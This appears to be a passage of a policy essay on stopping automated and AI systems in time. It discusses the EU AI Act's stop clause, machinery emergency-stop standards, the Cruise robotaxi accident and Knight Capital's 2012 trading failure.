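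Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe the oversight measures. AESIA suggests that providers include the mechanism or procedure the deployer can use to interrupt the system. The instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so a careful provider would explain when stopping the system is dangerous.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and robustness "may" come from technical redundancy, which "may" include back-up or fail-safe plans. Because these measures are optional, a provider can comply without any fail-safe plan. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness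 provisions.

The clearest guidance is in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties themselves. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in constraints that they cannot override. It also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

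The Act's closest equivalent to "timely" in the Geneva draft is the word "when" in Recital 73, which is arguably more useful because it concerns noticing and deciding. The recital's built-in constraints resemble the Geneva draft's limits on targets, area and duration.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification by requiring a check before any action, which avoids the need for a stop. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this double check disproportionate.

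### Invented example: 10,000 benefit decisions an hour

Suppose a national agency uses an AI system to decide applications for housing benefit, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The system issues 10,000 decisions an hour. At nine o'clock an update makes it misread an income field. An official notices at 9.20 and presses the stop button, which halts the system at once. By then it has issued about 3,333 decisions since the update.

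The agency, or at least its provider, has complied with the stop clause. No provision makes 20 minutes too long, and 20 minutes would be quick. If the official had learned of the fault from complaints, letters would have gone out all day, and the system would have made 80,000 decisions in eight hours.

The safe state is fairly easy to describe here. After the stop, no letters should go out, unfinished applications should return to a queue that caseworkers can open, and people who already receive the benefit should keep receiving it. Article 14(4)(e) requires such a state but does not list its features, so the agency has to work them out itself.

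The 3,333 decisions are much harder to deal with. If the fault affected one applicant in ten, about 333 letters are wrong, and nobody knows which. At 15 minutes per case, rechecking them all would take 833 hours, or a little over two weeks for ten caseworkers. The nearest provision is Article 14(4)(d), under which overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". This lets the agency correct decisions one at a time, but doesn't oblige anyone to recheck all 3,333. Reversing an output in the software also doesn't withdraw a letter that has legal effect, which would have to be done under national administrative law.

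Article 26 helps a little because it requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so the agency can find out who received a decision between 9.00 and 9.20. Article 20 requires the provider to repair or disable the software, but that doesn't help the people who received wrong letters.

AESIA's guide gives a similar example, a system for granting social aid, and recommends that a public official validate every proposal before it takes effect. AESIA advises this oversight for high-risk uses even when the volume of decisions is high, though it admits that volume often makes it impossible. If officials at the agency in the example needed only 30 seconds per decision, 10,000 decisions an hour would keep more than 83 of them busy without a break, and an official who has 30 seconds will mostly agree with the machine.

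An easier remedy would be for the agency to hold each letter for an hour before sending it. The official who pressed stop at 9.20 could then catch all 3,333, provided the button also froze the outgoing post. Applicants would wait an hour longer for a decision that used to take weeks. The Act does not specifically require such a delay, but a provider that took Article 9 seriously would struggle to explain why it had not considered one.

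### Invented example: a grid controller that acts in a tenth of a second

Suppose an AI system protects a regional electricity grid by disconnecting parts of it when the supply becomes unstable. It measures, decides and acts within a tenth of a second, so it can act ten times a second. Safety components in the supply of electricity are high-risk under Annex III.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant solely to optimise performance does not count unless its malfunction would endanger health and safety. The grid company therefore could not avoid the stop clause by describing its controller as an optimiser.

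A faulty sensor now sends the controller false readings showing that the grid is overloaded. Each action the controller takes disconnects 5 megawatts. An engineer in the control room needs three seconds to notice the alarm and four more to decide and press the stop button. In those seven seconds the controller can act 70 times and disconnect 350 megawatts, enough for about 700,000 homes if each uses half a kilowatt.

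The button satisfies Article 14(4)(e) but is close to useless. A limit inside the system works better. If the controller cannot disconnect more than 50 megawatts without a person's approval, it has to pause after ten actions, which take one second and affect about 100,000 homes. Recital 73 describes this kind of constraint, and a fail-safe under Recital 75 could go further by halting the controller when its sensor readings conflict.

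Neither recital binds the provider, and Article 15 makes a fail-safe optional, so any binding requirement has to come from Article 9. Its duty to reduce risks through design ought to require a limit of this kind, because the limit is technically feasible and a button cannot control the risk. But that conclusion takes several steps, and a provider could dispute each of them. It could fairly object, for instance, that an emergency may require disconnecting 200 megawatts within two seconds to save the rest of the grid, so that a 50-megawatt limit would turn a controlled cut into a regional blackout. Defenders of automatic air defence make the same argument about waiting for a human.

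A safe halted state is also harder to find for the grid than for the benefits agency. Freezing every switch in its current position might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at six in the evening, when demand is climbing. The controller probably has to hand over to simpler protective equipment that is already running. The 2019 experts asked about this when they listed handing control to a human as a possible outcome, but the legal text has no equivalent.

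Actions under way are less of a problem, because an engineer can usually reconnect a line. No provision reverses the consequences of the outage, such as a lift stuck between floors.

### Standards and guidance

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general duties into requirements engineers can build to and test. The standard on human oversight has changed its number. In December 2025, AESIA listed a draft called prEN 18229-1 that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the document with that number, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European standards body CEN, covered only logging.

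The draft standard on AI trustworthiness now has a separate part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, gives 7 August 2026 as its publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. Providers who follow the standard can presume that they comply only after the standards bodies have dealt with the comments and approved a final version, and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

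According to DIN, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market, and is not specific to any sector. It is unlikely to set a stopping time in seconds, because one figure would have to suit both the grid controller and the benefits agency. It could still require providers to work out a time for their own system and test it. A separate draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the subject of Article 9 and may matter just as much for fast systems.

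The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, in 2024. It covers whether a person can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, how control passes to a human, and what that handover requires. These topics fit the grid controller well, because its safe state depends on who or what takes over. But the specification is voluntary, and following it does not give a provider a presumption of compliance with the Act.

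AESIA's guide is the most concrete official reading of the clause so far. The agency developed it in a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI regulation and revised it on 10 December 2025. It has no legal force, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the new EU amendments. Its main recommendation on stopping is that every high-risk system, whatever its level of autonomy, must have a mechanism for "immediate deactivation". The deployer should also have a business continuity plan so that the system's work can resume.

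This goes beyond the Act in two ways. The word "immediate" adds a time condition that the clause lacks, and deactivation is a stronger condition than a halt. The continuity plan is a practical way to approach the safe state, because the deployer has to consider who depends on the system. AESIA's other main example, an insulin pump whose doses a doctor validates, shows why the plan is necessary, since the software can halt instantly but the patient will still need insulin that evening. However, "immediate" describes only how fast the mechanism works, not how soon an official notices a fault.

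AESIA uses "human on the loop" differently from the weapons debate. For AESIA, it means oversight after the event, in which the system acts alone and a person may reverse the result later. AESIA advises against this for high-risk uses because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. Readers who move between the two fields could easily mistake the shared term for agreement.

The guide also proposes a "forced error" mode, a test that the Patriot crews of 2003 could have used. The provider makes the system produce deliberate mistakes in a test environment, such as an aid payment that does not match a family's income, and the deployer checks whether staff catch them. AESIA intends this to measure overconfidence in the system among staff. If the deployer also timed the responses, it could estimate how long its staff take to notice an error and decide what to do.

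The European Commission has yet to explain the stop clause. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, published in May 2026, cover only which systems are high-risk. According to the draft, guidelines on the requirements themselves will follow, but none of these guidelines will be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the stop clause, but its deadline of 1 August 2027 covers only guidelines on how the Act fits together with product safety law.

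### When the duty starts

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the stop clause would have begun to apply to the uses in Annex III.

The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the availability of standards. The final law instead set fixed dates, December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products, which apply whether or not the standards are ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* points out. If the oversight standard is late again, providers will have to comply with only the clause's wording to guide them.

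Many systems will not have to comply on those dates, and some may never have to. The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the amending law, a single unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a company sells one copy of an applicant-ranking program in November 2027, it can go on selling the program without a stop function as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies update most software often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. A company might even hesitate to add a better stop function in case that change made the whole Act apply to the system.

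Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they have been changed. The benefits agency in the example could therefore run an older system for more than two and a half years after the clause starts to apply to new ones.

The amendments also took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so a robot arm with an AI safety component should face a similar rule there. For lifts, medical devices and other products that remain under the Act, the Commission may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Until then, a maker of medical devices cannot be sure that the stop clause will apply to it in full.

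### Is the open wording a weakness?

There is a good case for open wording, because one clause has to cover software that ranks job applicants, a grid controller and a lift. A rule precise enough for one would make no sense for the others. Defining a safe state in 2024 might also have ruled out better designs developed later. Open wording is also normal in EU product law, where legislation usually sets the aim and standards supply the detail.

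Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, accept that systems differ, and that an overseer of a self-driving car needs sustained vigilance while one who checks credit scores may need training in ethical reasoning. But they worry that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". A provider defending a design after an accident can always argue that it was the best possible one in the circumstances. Small firms, on the other hand, may be too unsure of what the law requires to use AI at all.

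This worry is stronger because most providers assess their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies certify only biometric systems. The suppliers of the benefits system and the grid controller would check their own work against the clause and declare that it complied. Authorities can inspect them later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but inspectors would have to apply the same vague wording.

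Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button", which is quick but reveals little. The Patriot system would have passed such a checklist in 2003. An auditor could also test overseers on the system for a set period to see whether they spot its errors and step in when they should. This gives much better evidence, but it is expensive, the results may not apply in another workplace, and someone must decide how often to repeat the test. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing people where the checklist gives no clear answer.

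The need to cover many products justifies leaving the safe state undefined, but it is a poor reason to omit any mention of time, since Articles 20 and 26 apply to the same range of systems and use the terms "immediately" and "without undue delay". The Act could also have treated stopping times, which vary between products, the way it treats accuracy. Article 15 sets no level of accuracy, but it requires every provider to declare its system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act has no such rule for stopping, so the benefits agency could compare how often two systems are wrong, but their instructions need not state how long either one takes to halt or what it will finish first.

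## Safe halted states: emergency stops on machines and the Cruise robotaxi accident

Factory machines have had detailed stopping rules for decades. The rules specify things that Article 14(4)(e) leaves to the provider, including what happens to the power, how a machine may restart, and how close people may come to it given its stopping time. Most of the detail is in standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which manufacturers use to show that they comply with EU machinery law.

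### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the motion. The second column below follows Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the machines are examples.

| Category | Power to the moving parts | A machine it suits | Where it would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
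| 0 | Goes off at once | A slow, heavily loaded conveyor belt, which friction halts almost immediately | A large saw blade, which would keep spinning |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | The saw blade, which its motor can brake | A machine whose controller has crashed and cannot brake it |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | A robot arm holding a windscreen while a worker checks the fit | A press with a worker's hand inside |

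Cutting the power at once works even when the control software has failed, but parts that are already moving don't stop immediately. If someone cuts the power to a lathe spinning a steel bar 50 times a second, the bar might coast for 20 seconds and turn another 500 times. If the motor instead brakes the bar for two seconds before losing power, the bar turns only 50 more times. Gravity can also move parts after a shutdown. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop even if the compressed air supply has shut down safely.

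A category 2 stop holds the load up but relies on the controller to keep the machine still. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, manufacturers may therefore use it only for changing operating modes, not for shutting down in danger. It is useful for ordinary pauses in work. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that the company's robot arms stay on their planned path during such a stop, so an arm inside a car body should not swing into the door frame.

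The same categories would fit a payment program, which an operator could stop immediately, even mid-transfer, shut down after the transfer, or pause with its queue intact. The AI Act's term "safe state" does not distinguish between these three kinds of stop. With numbered categories, a designer can write down which kind a button triggers, and an inspector can check it.

### What an emergency stop must do

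ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but must not impair functions that protect people, such as fire suppression or releasing someone trapped. If a press closes on a worker's sleeve, the button must not disable the mechanism that opens the press.

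An emergency stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it, and restarting the machine then requires a separate command. Article 14(4)(e) has no rule about restarting, so an AI system that halted on command and resumed by itself a minute later would arguably satisfy its literal wording.

ISO also requires designers to make the button safe to press without the operator having to think about the consequences. Operators can then decide faster, because they don't have to wonder whether stopping the machine will drop a load on a colleague. The designer has to prevent such accidents in advance by choosing how sharply the machine brakes, in what order its parts shut down and which parts stay on. One of ISO's examples is a magnetic chuck, a magnet that holds a piece of metal while a machine grinds it. If the magnet lost power while the grinding wheel was still turning, the piece could fly off,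 so the magnet has to stay on while the wheel stops.

ISO treats the emergency stop as a supplement that may not replace guards or other safety functions. Leuze explains that it ranks below automatic protective devices and changes to the machine's design because a person has to trigger it. The American rule on autonomous weapons partly reverses that order by exempting some weapons from senior review because an operator can step in.

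The machinery standards also cover stop commands that cannot get through. On some long conveyors, workers stop the belt by pulling a rope that runs beside it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency stop standard, required the machine to stop automatically if the rope broke, though it noted that this might be difficult in places such as open-cast mines. A drone that deactivates when its radio link fails follows the same principle, although an enemy may break the drone's link deliberately.

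Machinery standards also reduce the difficulty of fitting one general rule to many different products, which is the main argument for the AI Act's open wording. The general standard does not apply to hand-held machines or to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Where a standard for a particular type of machine differs from the general one, it takes precedence. A rule for presses can therefore be precise without imposing unsuitable requirements on conveyors.

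The legal duty behind these standards comes from EU law. The Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These two conditions can conflict, since a crane that halts in a tenth of a second may swing its load into someone. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the oversight requirements for AI in machinery come from this Regulation. The law will therefore require a robot arm's emergency stop to be fast, but it sets no such requirement for the stop on a system that decides benefit claims.

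### A distance that depends on the stopping time

ISO 13855 relates a machine's stopping time to the speed at which a person approaches it. The standard covers protective devices such as light curtains, which are rows of light beams that halt a machine when a hand interrupts them. The long-standing formula for how far the curtain must be from the danger was S = K × T + C, where S is the distance, K is the person's approach speed, T is the time between the hand reaching the curtain and the machine stopping, and C allows for how far the hand can reach before the curtain detects it.

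The November 2024 edition changed the formula to S = K × T + DDS + Z. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, DDS replaces C, and Z is a new allowance for factors such as measurement errors and worn brakes. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current constants. K is 2,000 millimetres per second for arms and 1,600 for walking. The distance must be at least 100 millimetres. If the arm speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, but the result must be at least 500.

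Take an invented press with a light curtain, a DDS of 130 millimetres and a Z of 20.

| Time to halt | Distance at 2,000 mm/s | Distance at 1,600 mm/s | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 350 mm | Not permitted | 350 mm |
| 0.2 seconds | 550 mm | 470 mm | 500 mm |
| 0.4 seconds | 950 mm | 790 mm | 790 mm |

The formula is a version of the comparison between total stopping time and time to harm, because the machine must stop before the hand reaches it. The curtain detects the hand, so nobody has to notice or decide anything. A factory with only 350 millimetres of space needs a press that stops in 0.1 seconds. If worn brakes double that time, an inspector can measure the failure with a timer and a ruler.

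Even the constants for human reach change. Some presses run only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand. The new edition raised the reach allowance for such buttons, when they have no cover, from 250 to 550 millimetres, so a designer using the old figure would put them 300 millimetres too close to the hazard.

In August 2026, IBF Solutions reported that a lawsuit by ISO and IEC over free public access to harmonised standards was delaying the edition's listing in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers cannot rely on the edition to presume compliance until it is listed.

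The formula works because people's arms move at roughly the same speed in every factory. AI systems have no standard speed, but a provider can limit how fast a system acts or add a delay between its decisions and their effects. In the invented benefits agency, holding each letter for an hour would serve the same purpose as moving the curtain further from the press.

### The accident in San Francisco

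Designers of factory machines usually know where the machine will be when it halts, but designers of driverless cars do not, so they cannot choose one safe way to stop in advance. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them came to a safe enough stop and then moved again.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had commissioned and paid for, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which relied on data from Cruise. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, reanalysed the material in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that it showed Cruise in the best possible light.

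At about 9.29 p.m. a pedestrian crossed 5th Street against the signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which had nobody on board. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
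| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

Between its two stops the car dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

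Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the pedestrian, which was about when she landed in its lane. The car's braking command came 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman objected that the car had enough time if it had reacted at once, and that it had earlier warnings. Nearly five seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider whether the two might hit each other. Koopman's point about the earlier warnings is stronger than his point about the final 0.78 seconds, which left no time for detection.

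This disagreement does not affect the dragging. By 1.78 seconds the car was standing still, and staying there would have prevented everything that followed.

### Minimal risk condition

The car moved off to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The engineering standards body SAE International uses this term in J3016, its classification of driving automation, for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the condition need not have the lowest possible risk, and that SAE disclaims any role for J3016 as a safety document. The definition also concerns the risk of a crash, and the car had already been in one when it moved off.

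Cruise had five "degraded states" for technical malfunctions. In the two mildest, the car kept driving. In the third, it pulled over to a safe place at the side of the road. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, it stopped quickly in its own lane. The stops became simpler as the car lost more functions, which is sensible because a car that has lost its main driving functions should not be trying to find a place to pull over.

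Cruise's software followed a separate procedure after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe the impact seemed. The aim was "to minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". These goals can conflict, since a car stopped over an injured person should stay where it is even though it disrupts traffic.

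Cruise had good reason to worry about stationary cars, though. Its taxis had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. In December 2022 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became stuck, both of which it said could increase the risk of a crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have pushed the designers towards moving the car promptly.

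### Why the car drove on

Exponent found that the car moved because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software inferred the point of impact from the object's recorded position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so low in front of the car that its laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side.

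A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end. But the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.

The car's failure to recognise her as a person did not affect this response, because the software treated everything the car hit, apart from vehicles and other large objects, as a possible person. So the car drove on even though its software treated the collision as one with a human being. Koopman called this a poor approach to safety. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have continued without investigating.

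Exponent found no failed sensor, broken part or software fault that could have contributed, so a supervisor looking for a malfunction would have found none. The car finally stopped because one wheel had been spinning against the pedestrian's body, and its software classified the resulting difference in wheel speed as a mechanical problem. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might otherwise have travelled 100 feet (about 30 metres).

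The remote staff had no chance to intervene. They connected within five seconds, but the car had paused for only 0.05 seconds before moving off. If an operator needed five seconds to connect, ten to look at the video and five to decide, the car would have had to wait 20 seconds.

### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November 2023 and updated the collision detection software. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same accident. The report describes no change to the map and no pause for remote staff, so the software alone would still determine whether the car moved after a collision, though with better information.

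Koopman wanted more safeguards after a collision. Before the car moves again, its software should have located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. The car should also wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks the road.

Stopping the fleet took much longer than stopping the car. At 3.45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise's leadership discussed it that morning, but the driverless fleet kept running. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its remaining driverless cars two days later, 23 days after the engineer's message.

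Cruise spent most of that time estimating how often the problem could recur. Its estimate was one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one every three and a half months at the higher rate and about one every three years at the lower rate. The lower rate looks doubtful, because the fleet had driven only a little over five million miles when the accident happened. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision by then would have been about 5%, compared with nearly 40% at the higher rate.

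Withholding information also delayed the stop. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that on 3 October Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which it learned of from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to show officials a video of the dragging without mentioning it, and that internet problems may have kept them from seeing it properly. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for not fully reporting the crash to NHTSA, according to Fortune (2024).

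The AI Act does not apply in California, and even in Europe Article 14 would not govern such a car directly, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to EU vehicle law. For the systems the Act does cover, spending three weeks calculating how often a fault will recur would be hard to reconcile with the deployer's duty to suspend use, which does not depend on that rate.

### Staying put, moving aside and keeping the power on

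Pulling over is the right response in other situations, even though the accident makes it look reckless. The table lists a few for a driverless car.

| Situation | Stay put | Pull over | Keep the power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person underneath | Right | Drags the person | Rescuers can talk to remote staff, but the car could move |
| Stopped across a fire station's exit | Blocks the engines | Right | The car needs it to move |
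| Sensor failure on a fast road | Risks a collision from behind | Right, if the car can still steer | The car needs it to steer |
| Battery on fire after a crash | Right if people can get out safely | May bring the fire closer to others | May make the fire worse |

A rule that required every driverless car to stop where it was and cut its power would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, but it would also leave cars blocking fire engines. Requiring every car to move out of traffic would cause more accidents like this one. The software has to identify which situation the car is in, and Cruise's software got that wrong just after a violent impact with someone the car's scanners could barely detect.

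ISO's rule on resetting suggests a design that requires less knowledge of the situation. After a collision that might involve a person, the car could stay where it is until a human releases it. A wrong classification would then block traffic for some minutes rather than injure someone. In the fire station example, the car would block the exit until someone answered, so the company would need enough staff to respond within seconds.

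Remote staff can be wrong too. They first described the San Francisco crash as a minor collision, and neither of the short videos the car sent them in the first minutes showed the dragging. An operator who had only the first clip might have approved the pull-over. But according to an interviewer's notes, one operator reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, which should be reason enough to leave a car where it is.

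Emergency crews reached the car about eight minutes after the crash. They used its communications link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed her, which they could not have done if the car had shut down completely. The safe state at that point was a partial shutdown, much like the grinding machine with its magnet on. The car had to be unable to drive but still able to communicate.

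## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the kill function in EU trading rules

When a trading system halts, its owner is still bound by the trades it has already made. Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, faced this problem on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, settled its case against Knight with the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

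### The eighth server

Knight's order router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. To buy 10,000 shares, it might send out twenty orders for 500 and stop once the customer had the full amount. The SEC calls the customer's order the parent and the smaller ones its children.

The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for retail investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for it. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, which had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server without it.

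Power Peg no longer stopped when a customer's order was full. A counter had originally triggered the stop, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

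Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning and turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would need to buy back. These positions eventually cost Knight more than $460 million. Its orders also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

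### Why staff could not stop it

The first sign of trouble came at about 8.01 a.m., long before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had about an hour and a half to act before the harm began, far longer than any Patriot crew had, but did not use that time.

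After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Knight's main risk screen raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. When trading was heavy, the screen also lagged and showed wrong figures.

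Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the router went on trading while they looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was understandable, since the new code was the obvious change that day, but Power Peg was still on those servers, and without the new code, more customer orders set it off.

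Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. Staff need to know what has gone wrong to repair a system, but not to press its stop button.

### The missing limits and the cost per minute

Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but checked very little of what came out. The SEC described several gaps:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's systems registered that the customers' orders were full, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.
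- The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, which was not linked to anything that could block an order.
- No limit on the whole firm's exposure stopped orders automatically.
- A cap on prices did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included all 212.

Knight knew how to build such a limit, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses became too large. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

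Knight's loss works out at about $10.2 million a minute. The table assumes that it accumulated at a constant rate over the 45 minutes.

| Router stops after | Loss by then | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None |

The failed repair set off more runaway orders, so Knight probably lost less per minute at the start than on average. A smaller position is also easier to sell without moving the price. An early stop would therefore probably have saved somewhat more than the table shows.

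Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out erroneous orders. It agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, about a fortieth of the loss. The SEC (2013) described this as its first enforcement case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

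### How the EU regulation works

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues. The regulation's controls apply at different stages of an order.

Before the algorithm runs, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. It must also make sure someone can switch the algorithm off if necessary when markets are under stress.

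Before an order leaves the firm, its systems must block it if the price is outside a set range or if the value or number of shares is unusually large. They must also cap the number of messages the firm sends to a venue. Another control, the execution throttle, counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated member of staff re-enables it, much as an emergency stop on a machine lasts until a person resets it.

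Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so limits on the size of single orders would probably have let them through. A throttle that disabled the router as soon as any customer order had produced 100 trades would have caught them. Even if all 212 orders had reached that number together, Power Peg would have made 21,200 trades instead of 4 million. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $2.4 million.

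While orders are in the market, the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must both monitor trading in real time. The system must generate alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. The AI Act's stop clause and the Geneva draft contain no such figure. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $850,000 in losses every five seconds.

The five-second limit covers the time until the alert appears, not the time until somebody reads it. After that, staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act "as soon as possible". The regulation does shorten decision time in one way, by requiring firms to test their communication channels so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

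EU trading rules require every firm to have a kill function, an emergency means of "immediately" cancelling any or all of its waiting orders at any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. It can then cancel the orders of one faulty program and leave the rest, which Knight's staff could not have done quickly from a mixed account.

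Read literally, the kill function cancels orders but does not stop the program that sends them. Suppose a faulty program has 2,000 orders waiting and sends 300 more every second. If a trader cancels all 2,000 and does nothing else, there will be 3,000 new ones ten seconds later. The regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or system, which a firm needs to use at the same time as the kill function.

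### Trades that stand

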